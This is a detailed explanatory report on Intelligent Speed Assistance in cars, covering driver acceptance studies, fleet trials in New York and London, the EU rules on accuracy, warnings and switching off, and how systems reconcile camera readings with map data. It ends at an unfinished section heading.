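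When Reagan and Cicchino adjusted for drivers' habits and opinions, the differences in acceptability were no longer statistically significant. Compared with speed control, drivers were still 28 per cent more likely to say they would keep a warning on and 21 per cent more likely to say they would keep the resisting pedal on. But the adjustment may have removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate, because it included drivers' opinions of how useful and effective ISA would be. Those opinions differed between the three groups, probably because of the descriptions the drivers had just been given.

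Researchers often distinguish acceptability, people's judgement of a system they have not used, from acceptance, their judgement after using it. The two can differ because a description conveys some features much better than others. People can easily imagine a car that won't accelerate while they overtake a lorry, but before using the system it is harder for them to imagine hearing the same beeps for the fortieth time, or to know how little effort an override takes.

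Drivers' opinions of ISA do not always improve with experience, though. Reagan and Cicchino cite a review with several studies in which drivers rated ISA more highly after using it, but in ISA-UK satisfaction fell in the first month before recovering, and in Lund the wish to switch off the pedal grew. What drivers learn depends on the system, including whether it breaks down, and on how long they have it. A short simulator drive can show that a sound is irritating, but not whether someone will still tolerate speed control after six months of other cars following too closely.

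Acceptability among the American drivers also depended strongly on tolerance, meaning how far over the limit a driver can go before the system responds. Raising the tolerance from 1–2 to 10 mph more than doubled the share of drivers who found the warning acceptable. But a 10 mph tolerance lets a driver reach 35 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit before the system responds. Reagan and Cicchino suggest a smaller tolerance near schools and in city centres, and a larger one on fast roads without pedestrians.

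The institute has since drafted a test that would reward cars for this sort of compromise. Under IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), published in June, testers would check that ISA comes back on whenever the car restarts and that it displays the limit from a road sign. They would then drive past signs for 25 and 45 mph at 5–9, 10–14 and at least 15 mph over the limit, and record how the car responds. If the driver can choose a tolerance, the testers would select the highest, restart the car and test whatever setting remains. This would identify cars that let the owner permanently silence warnings below 15 mph over the limit.

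The draft covers warnings in detail but has no test of how hard it is to override pedal resistance or speed control. The IIHS would run the tests on a straight, flat track in daylight and good weather, with clear signs, so a car could do well and still misread signs on real roads. The IIHS will decide how to turn the results into ratings after a first round of tests.

### Fleets where drivers cannot switch it off

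In a company or city vehicle, the employer can decide whether the driver can switch ISA off. New York City began fitting speed control to its own vehicles in 2022 and had equipped 500 by October 2024, according to its Department of Citywide Administrative Services (DCAS, 2024). The device stops the vehicle accelerating but does not brake. To help drivers get used to it, the city set it to act at 11 mph over the limit for most of the pilot, so a driver could still do 36 mph on a 25 mph street. Drivers can override the device only by pressing a dashboard button, which lifts the restriction for 15 seconds.

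Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reports that the first 50 cars covered 133,400 miles in about four months. Their drivers pressed the button more than 600 times, mostly in the early weeks, or roughly once every 220 miles. Even if every press allowed a full 15 seconds of speeding, 600 presses would add up to only two and a half hours, in what must have been thousands of hours of driving. By comparison, ISA-UK drivers overrode their system for about 9 per cent of their distance.

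The two figures are not directly comparable. New York's drivers had less reason to override, because they could already exceed the limit by 11 mph without pressing the button. Each override was also brief, so a driver would have to press the button 40 times to speed for ten minutes, while one kick would be enough in the Leeds simulator. The city said that the button could help in hazardous situations and that it would study what prompted drivers to use it.

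*New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles with ISA to 270 similar vehicles without it, over 60 days before and 60 days after activation. It counted only time when the driver had a chance to speed, defined as driving no slower than 5 mph below the limit. The share of that time spent driving more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17 to 1.14 per cent in the ISA vehicles, a drop of 64 per cent, and rose from 3.13 to 3.43 per cent in the comparison vehicles. Allowing for that rise, the reduction due to ISA would be about 67 per cent.

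Drivers spent as much time as before at speeds up to 11 mph over the limit, as one would expect from a device that did not act below that threshold. The benefit was smallest on 25 mph streets, where pedestrians are most likely to be. Severe speeding was already rare there and fell by 50 per cent, compared with 82 per cent on 50 mph roads. Yahoodik and colleagues propose a tolerance proportional to the limit, such as 20 per cent, which would allow 30 mph instead of 36 on a 25 mph street.

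The city also fitted ISA to 158 vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or repeated speeding alerts. The evaluation covers 130 of them for 30 days before and after installation. Severe speeding fell by 49 per cent, while speeding below the threshold rose slightly, perhaps because drivers who used to do 15 mph over the limit now did 10 mph over. These results are preliminary and have no comparison group. Because the city chose vehicles with unusually bad records, which tend to improve somewhat by chance, ISA may not account for the whole reduction.

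Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026) reports that the worst drivers improved most, a claim that calls for caution for the same reason. In the main group, 109 of the 115 vehicles with the worst records improved, compared with 89 of the 116 with the best. These counts don't show how much each vehicle improved, and a vehicle that rarely speeds has little room to improve. They also track vehicles rather than drivers, and several employees may share a vehicle. Still, the results give no sign that habitual speeders found a way around the device. By May 2026 the programme had reached 20 agencies, including the Administration for Children's Services, which had ISA on all 104 of its vehicles.

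Map errors caused problems even in a fleet with central control. New York has fast roads that run above or beside slow ones, and the device sometimes applied the wrong limit and held a vehicle back. Staff corrected the limits by hand in the affected areas so that drivers would not need the override button to reach the legal speed. The tracking data that Yahoodik and colleagues used had similar errors, so they corrected the limits on faster roads with city records. This gave them a better check on the legal limit than the ISA-UK researchers had.

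### London's vans and buses

Transport for London (TfL) began fitting speed control to its support vehicles in 2021. Speeding incidents fell by 62 per cent on about 360 vehicles, according to Road Safety Awards' *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) on the TfL fleet*. Harsh braking, cornering and acceleration did not increase, and the vehicles made about as many trips as before. The drop was largest on fast roads, as in New York. Yahoodik and colleagues cite reductions of 89 per cent in 60 mph zones and 60 per cent in 20 mph zones.

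TfL had already tested ISA on buses. *Successful trials prove effectiveness of speed limiting technology on buses* (2016) reported that buses on two routes stayed within the limit 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Yahoodik and colleagues report that the share of time spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 15 to 1 per cent on one route and from 18 to 3 per cent on another.

These reductions in speeding have not clearly led to fewer injuries. TfL's *BSS Benefits Realisation Analysis* (2026) compares casualties on bus routes with and without ISA. Routes with ISA did not consistently do better. They did significantly better in collisions where the bus was making a manoeuvre that might involve high speed, which ISA should affect most. But the rate of deaths and serious injuries rose on both sets of routes, and significantly more on those with ISA. The analysis calls for further investigation of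 this. One reason for the limited benefit may be that London buses rarely exceed the limit by much, so ISA removes many small excesses and few dangerous ones. That would not explain a larger rise in deaths and serious injuries, but differences between the routes might.

ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024) describes the two fleets' speed control as much more effective than the sound warning that meets the EU's minimum requirements. That is probably right, but neither result shows it, because both compare speed control with no ISA at all.

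### What fleet managers heard from drivers

The IIHS has also published interviews about the practical side of fleet use. For *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues contacted 13 fleets, eight of which had used speed control. Most of the eight were private haulage or passenger companies. Speeding fell in all eight. One fleet had been getting six to eight speed camera tickets a week, then got only one in nine weeks.

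The eight fleets gave drivers different amounts of freedom. Four allowed no override, two of them holding vehicles to the exact limit and two setting the device slightly above it. Two used the exact limit but let drivers override it, and one was trying out both an override and a higher threshold. The eighth did not give its settings. Overrides typically lasted 10 or 30 seconds, and some fleets limited how often drivers could use them, for instance to two per trip or one every two minutes. The higher thresholds were 2 to 5 mph over the limit, much stricter than New York's 11 mph.

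Safety and legal liability both influenced these choices. Two fleets used the exact speed limit because a company that permits even slight speeding might look negligent in court after a crash. Private drivers don't have this reason to prefer a strict setting.

Seven fleets had trouble with wrong limits, and all seven relied on maps without cameras. The system might give a lorry joining a motorway the limit for the street beside the slip road. Maps also missed new roadworks and school limits that apply only at certain times. Most fleets could get an error corrected within a day, sometimes within 15 minutes, and many managers thought errors became rarer as drivers reported those on their usual routes. Fleets have a considerable advantage over private drivers here, because a haulage firm has regular routes and someone whose job is to chase the supplier. A private driver who reports a wrong limit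 may never find out whether anyone has fixed it.

In all but one fleet, drivers reacted badly at first. Some thought they didn't need the device because they already drove safely. Others feared merging too slowly into fast traffic, or provoking aggressive drivers behind them. In one fleet, drivers felt pressure to meet schedules that required speeding. Bus drivers in Lund may have had a similar problem. Those with the resisting pedal gave way to pedestrians somewhat less often than other bus drivers, though the difference was not significant. Várhelyi and colleagues thought these drivers might be making up time to keep to the timetable.

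In one fleet, some drivers refused to take out vehicles with ISA after it had applied incorrect limits. Some drivers also thought ISA was braking for no reason, when the braking came from a separate collision warning system. Drivers who cannot tell which system made an error may lose trust in the wrong one. Managers found that it helped to explain that the ISA device could not apply the brakes.

Managers said that drivers accepted ISA more over time, but they described this acceptance with words such as "resigned" and "got over it". Some drivers came to value the protection from tickets and from blame after a crash. New recruits objected less, perhaps because they had never driven the company's lorries without ISA. A very small number of drivers at two fleets left because of it, so any later impression that the workforce accepts ISA excludes their views. Yahoodik and colleagues interviewed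 managers who had volunteered, not drivers, so the accounts help identify problems but cannot show how most drivers feel.

### The device and the boss

Fleet drivers may slow down simply because they know their employer may be watching. New York's fleet department tracks more than 29,000 vehicles and also manages the speed limit maps and ISA controls, according to City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Signs Executive Order to Make City Fleet Safer* (2026). The New York evaluation still gives good reason to credit the device with most of the reduction in severe speeding. The comparison vehicles also carried tracking equipment, and their severe speeding did not fall. Drivers with ISA also did not reduce their speeding below the 11 mph threshold, as they might have if they had simply felt watched.

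The New York figures give a fair idea of what speed control does while it is on, but the low number of overrides probably understates how often private motorists would override it. Pressing a button on purpose is easy to record and hard to excuse as a moment's inattention, and the New York drivers had an employer who might ask why they did it. Yahoodik and colleagues note that the city can change a vehicle's settings remotely if its driver keeps misusing the override. Nobody has compared how often the same drivers would press the button with and without this oversight.

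Among the 13 fleets, the need for supervision seemed to depend on the design. Both fleets whose ISA only gave warnings disciplined drivers for repeated speeding or planned to. None of those using or planning speed control mentioned needing to, and one had cut the time it spent coaching drivers by a quarter because it now had to coach them only about speeding downhill. The numbers are tiny, but drivers can ignore a warning, so an employer who wants them to obey it has to follow up. Speed control leaves much less to follow up, except for speeding downhill, which a device that cannot brake cannot prevent.

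## The EU rule on accuracy, warnings and switching off

Fleet managers can decide which form of ISA their drivers get and whether those drivers may switch it off. For private motorists in the EU, carmakers choose the system within limits set by two regulations. Regulation 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation, requires ISA on new vehicles, along with other features such as automated emergency braking. Delegated Regulation 2021/1958, the technical rule for ISA, covers how accurate the system must be, how it may warn drivers and how they can turn it off.

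From 6 July 2022, the requirement applied to new vehicle types, meaning designs that had not yet received official approval for sale. Manufacturers could keep selling previously approved models without ISA until 7 July 2024, when the requirement extended to every new car, van, bus and lorry. It does not apply to vehicles already on the road.

### Where Great Britain stands

Press reports have disagreed about whether the rule applies to British drivers. Highways News' *ISA* repeats Birmingham Live's claim that from 7 July all cars sold in UK dealerships would have "mandatory" speed limiters, retrofitted if necessary, but also notes that the UK had not adopted the EU regulation.

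According to the Department for Transport's consultation *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (January 2026), ISA is not mandatory in Great Britain, because the EU regulation took effect after the UK had left. It is mandatory in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps some EU product rules in force there. Many new cars in Great Britain have ISA anyway, since manufacturers generally sell the same designs in both markets.

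On 16 July 2026 the Department for Transport announced that it would make 18 safety technologies, including ISA, compulsory on mass-produced vehicles. The consultation had proposed using the EU's technical rule for ISA. Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026) reported in late July that the government still had to develop the legislation, and that new vehicle types would have to comply 12 months after it came into force. Most other new vehicles would have 24 months, according to GreenFleet's *Government confirms mandatory vehicle safety technologies*. Even if the law had taken effect on the day of the announcement, ISA would not have become compulsory on all new mass-produced cars before July 2028. *All new vehicles in Britain to be fitted with life-saving technology*, from Brake, a road safety charity that had campaigned for the change,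 gives the starting date as "next year", which is too early for all new vehicles.

GreenFleet also reports that a majority of respondents backed each of the 18 technologies, but that ISA and emergency lane keeping had less support than the others.

### Right for nine-tenths of the distance

To get a car approved in the EU, the manufacturer has to show in a real-world driving test that the system displays the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance. The system must also be right for at least 80 per cent of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and other dual carriageways.

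The lower minimum for urban roads allows considerable error in town. Suppose the test covers 100 km of urban roads, 200 km of non-urban roads and 100 km of motorway. A car that gets the limit wrong for 20 km in town can still pass if it is right for 280 of the other 300 km. The test treats limits that are too high and too low the same, so a car whose errors mostly cause false warnings can get the same score as one whose errors mostly cause missed warnings.

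The test also leaves out many of the conditions in which cameras have trouble. The European Commission requires this accuracy only where signs are of standard design, properly placed, undamaged and uncovered, and where there is no fog, heavy rain or snow. The dirty sign outside the school in the earlier example would not have counted against the car. Where national limits vary with the weather, the time of day or the driver's experience, the system may assume the most common case. On French motorways the limit falls from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a car that still showed 130 would comply with the rule, and its driver would get no warning at 125.

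The manufacturer agrees on the route with the approval authority and the technical service that carries out the test. The route must be on public roads in the EU and must not be so extreme that it would decide the result by itself. For the rest of the EU, the manufacturer submits documents showing that it has looked for difficult situations in each country and checked the quality of its maps.

Cars must maintain this accuracy for at least 14 years. Manufacturers have to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, but may charge a reasonable fee after that. If owners of older cars decide not to pay, wrong limits will probably become more common as the cars age and change hands.

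The campaign group ETSC wanted a higher standard. Its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2020) asked for 95 per cent of the distance instead of 90. The draft also required event-based accuracy, which is the share of speed limit changes after which the displayed limit is correct. ETSC wanted this to be 99 per cent for signs with numbers and 95 per cent for other signs. The final rule judges real-world reliability by distance alone. The British research centre Thatcham Research has since called for the testing to change, as Salisbury reports in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (2026).

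The Commission describes ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" that need not interpret signs better than an average driver. The driver remains responsible for keeping to the limit, and the owner's manual has to explain this. In effect, the Commission accepts that a car may be wrong for a tenth of the distance because it assumes that the driver is still reading the signs.

### How the warning builds up

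Manufacturers can choose among four kinds of response when the car exceeds the perceived speed limit: pedal resistance, speed control, a flashing sign followed by a sound, and a flashing sign followed by a vibrating pedal. In the last two, called cascaded warnings, the sound or vibration comes only if the driver does not react to the sign.

The flashing must start within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the perceived speed limit. The delay before the sound or vibration depends on the car's speed, v, as a percentage of the perceived speed limit, P.

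| Speed as a percentage of the perceived speed limit | Delay before the sound or vibration |
|---|---|
| Over 100 | 6 seconds |
| 110 or more | 5 seconds |
| 120 or more | 4 seconds |
| 130 or more | 3 seconds |

These delays apply at a steady speed. Manufacturers may shorten them while the car is speeding up and lengthen them while it is slowing down. They may also replace the steps with a straight line, which makes the delay 16 − 10 × v/P seconds for speeds between 100 and 130 per cent of the perceived limit.

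If a driver is doing 57 km/h in a 50 zone that the car has read correctly, the speed is 114 per cent of the perceived limit. The sound may start after 5 seconds, or after 4.6 if the manufacturer uses the straight line. If a driver is doing a legal 50 km/h but the car has read the limit as 30, the speed is 167 per cent of the perceived limit and the sound may start after only 3 seconds. The law-abiding driver gets the quicker warning because the system cannot distinguish a large misreading from severe speeding. If the car had read 40, the speed would be 125 per cent of the perceived limit and the delay would be 4 seconds.

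Large misreadings may therefore cause a larger share of the quickest warnings than of the slower ones. In the British trials, drivers rarely went that far over the limit in town, even without ISA. If cars misread a 50 as a 30 even occasionally, those errors could cause a good part of the warnings that start after 3 seconds. A longer delay when a car appears to be improbably far over the limit would prevent some of these false warnings, but it would also delay warnings to the most dangerous speeders.

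The delay filters out some errors. At 50 km/h a car covers about 42 metres in 3 seconds, so if it misreads a sign and corrects itself within that distance, the driver sees a flash but hears nothing. The sound also does not start, or stops at once, if the driver brakes or takes their foot right off the accelerator. This prevents a needless sound when someone is already slowing down for a village, but when the car has the wrong limit, drivers can also silence it by slowing down unnecessarily.

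The system may not respond when a driver slightly exceeds the speed limit. Manufacturers can allow a tolerance of up to 3 per cent on the perceived limit, and a speedometer reading up to 1 km/h over counts as equal to the limit. Together these could delay the flashing in a 50 km/h zone until the speedometer passes 52.5 km/h. Since speedometers tend to read slightly high, the car's true speed might still be close to 50 km/h.

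### Five seconds of sound

The sound may not last more than 5 seconds, even if the driver keeps speeding or the limit changes again. A cascaded signal through the pedal may last up to 12 seconds. Pedal resistance used on its own must start within 1.5 seconds and may last up to 20 seconds.

After the sound stops, the driver usually gets no further warning until the car drops below the perceived speed limit and exceeds it again, or until the perceived limit falls. Someone who joins a motorway and drives steadily at 20 km/h over the limit for an hour may therefore hear only 5 seconds of sound. The sound also lasts 5 seconds for a driver on a long bypass that is still marked on the map as a village street.

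The cap makes ISA more tolerable when a car holds the same wrong limit for several kilometres, but it helps less when the reading keeps changing. Suppose someone drives at a steady 50 km/h past a row of side streets, and the car reads each street's 30 km/h sign before returning to 50. Each drop to 30 can trigger another sound if the error lasts more than 3 seconds, so the driver may hear a false warning at every side street.

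### Overriding, muting and switching off

Drivers can always override ISA and must be able to switch it off, fully or partly. Switching it off fully turns off the warning or speed control and, unless the manufacturer leaves it on, the limit display. The car must then show a constant light. If the driver turns off only the warning or speed control, the car must show a signal for at least 10 seconds or until the driver cancels it. Manufacturers may also let drivers turn off the sound or pedal signal but keep the flashing sign, or give them a button that mutes one warning at a time.

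Muting a single warning seems the best response to a single mistake, since the driver still gets the next warning. But a warning sound lasts at most 5 seconds, so it may be nearly over before the driver finds the button. Muting is more useful when the warning is a pedal that pushes back for up to 20 seconds.

Whatever the driver turns off comes back on the next time they start the car. Manufacturers can make this happen only if the driver's door has been opened, so that restarting the engine in a queue does not bring the warnings back. The only sound a driver may turn off permanently is a gentle chime that announces a change of speed limit.

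Switching ISA back on must not take more steps than switching it off, but the Commission set no minimum number of steps for the latter. ETSC had asked that switching off require a sequence of actions, so that drivers could more easily distinguish it from temporarily overriding the system. Requiring several steps might discourage people from turning ISA off on impulse, but drivers with a good reason to turn it off would also have to spend longer in menus, possibly while the car is moving.

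### What the reset gains and costs

Without the reset, a driver who turned ISA off once because of a wrong limit could leave it off for the life of the car. That driver would not find out if a map update later corrected the error, and someone who bought the car second-hand might never know it had ISA. The reset turns ISA back on for every trip, so drivers can see whether it has improved, and those who turned it off for one journey don't have to remember to turn it back on.

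The rule most inconveniences drivers whose cars often misread the speed limit. A commuter whose car misreads part of the usual route may want to switch ISA off twice a day, or 440 times over 220 working days. A driver who leaves it on and puts up with the false warnings will probably learn to ignore the correct ones too. A driver who switches it off out of habit before leaving home loses it for the whole trip, including in the village where it would have been right.

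A commuter may know where the car gets the speed limit wrong and trust it everywhere else. The rule does not require manufacturers to offer a setting for this, such as one that silences the warning on a single stretch of road. Without such a setting, the commuter has to keep all the warnings or turn them all off, and choose again the next day.

The reset probably works best on drivers who are only mildly annoyed by ISA, because many of them will not bother to switch it off every time. Determined speeders have more reason to switch it off, so the reset may keep ISA on for a large share of trips but prevent less speeding than that share suggests.

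### Whether to allow a sound at all

The most disputed part of the rule was the decision to allow sound warnings. ETSC wanted only two designs, a flashing sign with a resisting pedal and a flashing sign with speed control. It objected to both the cascaded sound and the vibrating pedal.

ETSC's case was partly legal. The General Safety Regulation requires feedback through the accelerator or some other "dedicated, appropriate and effective feedback". ETSC argued that nobody had studied cascaded sounds for ISA, so there was no evidence that they were effective. It also cited research suggesting that purely visual advice could prevent about 5 to 10 per cent of fatal collisions, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for a resisting pedal or speed control. TRL had estimated that the whole package of vehicle safety measures would prevent about 25,000 deaths in 15 years, but the estimate assumed ISA with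 feedback through the pedal.

ETSC also thought drivers would switch the sound off. It said drivers in the Leeds simulator study had found the sound the most annoying design, though in fact the vibrating pedal scored worse when drivers imagined being alone. A survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, had estimated a 90 per cent chance that a driver would switch off a system with a sound. Drivers who are deaf or hard of hearing might get no benefit from a sound.

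The best evidence on actual behaviour came from AmiGO, a navigation app by the mapping company TomTom. At ETSC's request, TomTom looked at more than 100,000 drivers who used the app between January and July 2020. The app's speed warning was off by default, but 79 per cent of users turned it on. Of those, 30 per cent later turned it off, which left it on for about 55 per cent of all users.

ETSC treats 30 per cent as a conservative estimate for cars, because the app's sound was less intrusive than the one in the draft rule. The figure might also be too low because these people had all chosen to have the warning. On the other hand, once they turned it off, it presumably stayed off until they turned it on again, whereas in a car it would return on the next trip. TomTom did not know why people turned it off. Still, the figures show that many drivers want some help with speed limits and that a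 good number of them tire of hearing the warning.

The Commission gave its reasons in a memorandum accompanying the text in the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021). Manufacturers needed a choice of designs because engines, hybrid systems and gearboxes differ, and not every design suits every vehicle. The Commission rejected a flashing sign alone because drivers miss some of the flashes, which made it an estimated 20 per cent less effective. Drivers reacted strongly to sounds but found them annoying. As a compromise, the cascade would add a short sound only if the driver had not responded to the flashing.

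Drivers cannot feel a pedal signal when their foot is off the pedal, so the Commission does not allow one while cruise control is on. The car must then either slow down by itself or use the flashing sign and the sound. A manufacturer that prefers a resisting pedal therefore also needs one of these other designs.

Neither side had tested the EU's warning. Unlike the repeated beeps in the Leeds study, the EU's sound soon stops, and it may not start at all if the driver responds to the flash. It could well be less annoying but might also do less to slow people down. Oliver Carsten, who led the Leeds study, told ETSC that he expected the delay to make the sound less effective and that drivers would probably still find it annoying.

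The memorandum also seems inconsistent, because it describes the four designs as equally safe and effective but later says there is no conclusive evidence about which would work better or annoy drivers less. A lack of evidence for a difference does not show that the designs are equal, and the existing studies favoured designs that physically make speeding harder. The Commission's better argument was that most of those studies used simulators and that nobody had yet driven a car with an EU-compliant system. It chose to allow all four designs and check the results later, while ETSC wanted the evidence first.

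### The data meant to settle it

To make that check possible, the European Commission required manufacturers to report three things to the authorities that approve their vehicles. These were the share of time or distance with ISA on and with it off, the share for which drivers observed or overrode the perceived speed limit, and the average time between ISA coming on and the driver switching it off. The authorities had to combine the figures and send them to the Commission on 7 July 2024, and then at least every six months for two years.

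Only the first set of figures had to be separate for each kind of feedback. The reports could therefore show whether drivers switch off a sound more often than speed control, but not necessarily whether drivers who leave the sound on slow down less, and the dispute was about both. Even a clear difference in switching off could have causes other than the kind of feedback, because cars with sounds and cars with speed control may come from different manufacturers, read signs with different accuracy and attract different buyers.

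The time before drivers switch ISA off could have been especially useful to know, but an average hides the difference between early and late switch-offs. A driver who turns ISA off within seconds of starting the car is acting out of habit, while one who does it after 40 minutes may be reacting to a false warning. If half the switch-offs come after 10 seconds and half after 40 minutes, the average is about 20 minutes, which describes neither group.

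Privacy rules limit the data further. Manufacturers must not link the figures to any individual car or driver, and may collect them from test fleets or from customers who have given explicit consent. People who drive test cars, or who agree to share data about their own speed, may well speed less and switch ISA off less than others. The Commission also cannot tell from these reports whether the fastest drivers are the ones switching it off.

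The duty to report ended in July 2026, when the first cars sold under the 2022 deadline were about four years old. The reports will therefore not cover how drivers treat ISA after the free map updates stop.

The Commission was due to assess the different kinds of feedback by 31 December 2025 and, if necessary, change the technical requirements. With one report every six months, it would have had three rounds of data by then. A wider review of the General Safety Regulation is due by July 2027, and ETSC (2026) welcomed the Commission's commitment to an evaluation that year. ETSC says some of the technical standards fell short because of industry pressure, claims that the technology was not ready, and ineffective data privacy rules.

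ETSC's *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026) lists better accuracy and effectiveness for ISA among the priorities for that review. But improvements might not reach every new car. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate category for electric cars up to 4.2 metres long. These cars would have to meet all current safety requirements, including ISA, but the Commission intends to exempt them from new ones for ten years. If the exemption goes ahead and covers changes to ISA, a small electric car built in 2035 could still have a system that meets only the 2021 standard.

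## When the map and the camera disagree

The EU rule specifies how often the displayed limit must be right, but manufacturers decide how the car works it out. The European Commission considers the most reliable arrangement to be a camera combined with satellite positioning and an up-to-date digital map. When the camera and the map give different limits, software in the car has to choose between them. HERE, which supplies speed limit maps to carmakers, notes that this software can vary between types of vehicle, so two cars with the same map may display different limits on the same street.

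### How cameras go wrong

Sometimes the camera misses a sign. *Når bilens ISA-system viser feil, hva kan det skyldes?* (2022), a Norwegian fact sheet on why ISA shows wrong limits, lists fog, dirty windscreens, bends and roadworks signs standing in front of the speed limit sign as causes. Electronic signs are a particular problem because their LEDs can dazzle the camera or appear to flicker. The Commission's catalogue of road signs therefore requires electronic signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second.

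At other times the camera correctly reads a sign that doesn't apply to the driver. Which?, the British consumer organisation, warns that speed assistance can pick up signs for parallel roads. Hyundai's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist malfunction and limitations* also lists signs attached to other vehicles and signs between the main road and an exit.

The camera may read a number that isn't on a road sign. The Norwegian fact sheet gives the example of a roadside advertisement for buns at 10 kroner, which a car could read as a limit of 10 km/h. Software can filter out some of these errors. Auto Express has suggested that British cars reject limits that do not exist in the UK, such as 100 mph, but this would not catch a real 30 sign that applies to a different road.

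### How maps go wrong

A map can be out of date. It normally holds only one limit for each place, so it cannot show the limit on an electronic sign that changes with the traffic, and it usually lacks the temporary limits at roadworks.

Even a perfect map gives the wrong limit if the software gets the car's position wrong. Lauffenburger, Bradai and colleagues explain in *Navigation and Speed Signs Recognition Fusion for Enhanced Vehicle Location* that satellite signals can drop out or reach the car by several paths. Maps also represent each road as a line along its centre, so the software may place a car on the main road when it is on the adjacent slip road.

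Some speed limit signs carry no number, so the car needs the national rules to work out the limit. In Belgium, the Commission expects a car to display 50 km/h after the sign for the start of a built-up area, but allows 30 if the car can detect that it is in a region with that lower limit. A car that cannot detect the region may therefore recognise the sign, display 50 where the limit is 30, and give no warning at 45. The 50 would still count as correct in the EU accuracy test. Some cars do not display these limits without a map. BMW tells i7 owners, for example, that without a navigation system the car does not display the limits that apply on entering a town or motorway.

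### Weighing one source against the other

A common method is to give each source a weight and choose the limit with the most combined support. A Siemens patent by Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Modal Speed Limit Assistant*, uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(l | x, m) ∝ p(x | l) × P(l | m)

Here l is a possible speed limit sign, x is the camera image and m is the map's information about the road. The first term on the right measures how well the image fits that sign, and the second measures how likely that sign is on such a road.

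In the patent's example, the real sign shows 80 km/h, but the camera scores 60 slightly higher, at 0.50 against 0.45 for 80. The map lists 80, so the system gives 80 a weight of 1 and 60 a weight of 0.7. Multiplying the scores by these weights gives 0.35 for 60 and 0.45 for 80, and the system correctly chooses 80. It would still choose 60 if the camera's score for 60 were more than about 1.4 times its score for 80.

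But the camera can only lower the limit given by the map. Bahlmann and colleagues assume that the true limit is never higher than the one in the map, because the two differ mainly at roadworks and electronic signs. They therefore give every higher limit a weight of zero. This stops the system from reading a 40 sign as a 90 in town, but if the council raises a limit from 50 to 70, the system will ignore the new sign until someone updates the map.

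Lauffenburger and colleagues tested a different method on a road where this assumption fails. The sign showed 110 km/h, but the map gave 50 because it classed the area as urban. Their method, belief theory, leaves part of each source's weight uncommitted to represent ignorance. The camera's weight was 0.81 on 110 and 0.10 uncommitted, while the map's was 0.50 on 50 and 0.35 uncommitted. The combined result was 110, with a score of 0.72, above the 0.6 required to accept a limit. The Siemens method would have given 110 a score of zero, however clearly the camera detected the sign. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, so it does not show which system would be right more often.

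### How long a reading lasts

The system also needs a rule for how long to keep a limit after the car passes the sign. Lauffenburger and colleagues reduced the confidence given to the camera's reading as time passed. The rules in owners' handbooks are simpler. According to Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)*, the car may stop displaying a sign after a certain distance without a new one, or when it detects a turn onto another road. In Mercedes-Benz's system, according to *Function of Traffic Sign Assist* (2020), the map can change the display at a motorway exit, at a town boundary, or when the last sign has not been repeated.

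If the car discards a reading too early, it may replace a correct limit with a wrong one. The Norwegian fact sheet describes a road signed at 90 km/h on which the display keeps dropping to the map's 70 and returning to 90 at the next sign. The display may also jump from 50 to 80 after a roundabout, because the software uses the map when it does not detect an expected new sign there. If the car keeps a reading too long, it shows the old limit on roads where that limit no longer applies. More speed limit signs could prevent some of these errors, and the Commission encourages governments to put them at junctions that are hard to interpret.

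Mazda also uses the driver's behaviour as evidence. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, when the map has no limit for the road, the car removes a limit from the display if it is going at least 30 km/h over that limit some time after the sign appeared. Few people drive at 80 past a genuine 50 sign, so it is sensible to guess that the displayed limit is wrong. But the limit also disappears for the few who do, and they are the most dangerous speeders.

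### When the sign takes precedence

The Commission states that real signs with numbers "should always take precedence" over other information in the car. This statement is in a recital, which gives reasons for the regulation and does not bind manufacturers by itself. But it is backed by a compulsory test in which testers put up at least three different speed limit signs that are missing from the car's map, and the car must display each limit within 2 seconds of passing the sign.

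The test is well designed for its purpose of ensuring that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks. But it does not check whether a car can pick the right sign out of several, because the testers must place the signs so that the car never has more than one in view.

Giving signs precedence over the map makes sense because signs are usually newer. But it also means the car follows the camera when the camera has read a sign it should have ignored, and both effects can occur on the same stretch of road.

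### A drive through roadworks

Suppose a car displays the limit its camera has just read, keeps it for 3 km and then switches to the map's limit. It is on a road with a normal limit of 90 km/h and a temporary limit of 50 km/h through 5 km of roadworks. The last row of the table shows the same road a week after the work has finished.

| Place | Map | Camera | Displayed | What the driver sees | Legal limit |
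|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the roadworks | 90 | 90 | 90 | An ordinary 90 sign | 90 |
| Start of the roadworks | 90 | 50 | 50 | A temporary 50 sign | 50 |
| 3 km into the roadworks | 90 | No new sign | 90 | Cones, and a lorry hiding the next 50 sign | 50 |
| A week later | 90 | 50 | 50 | An open road and an old sign, half turned away | 90 |

At the start of the roadworks, the car uses the correct limit because the camera's reading takes precedence over the map's incorrect one. Three kilometres later, the camera's reading expires, and a driver doing 70 among the workers gets no warning. If the car has speed control, it will now let the driver accelerate to 90. The driver can see that the roadworks have not ended, but neither the map nor the camera can supply that information.

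A driver doing a legal 85 can get a false warning when a roadworks crew has not properly covered a sign or turned it away. The Norwegian fact sheet mentions this cause.

In both the second and last rows, the map has 90 and the camera reads 50, but the legal limit is different. No method of weighing the camera against the map can get both rows right from these readings alone. The car would also need information on whether the roadworks are still there.

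### A drive past a slip road

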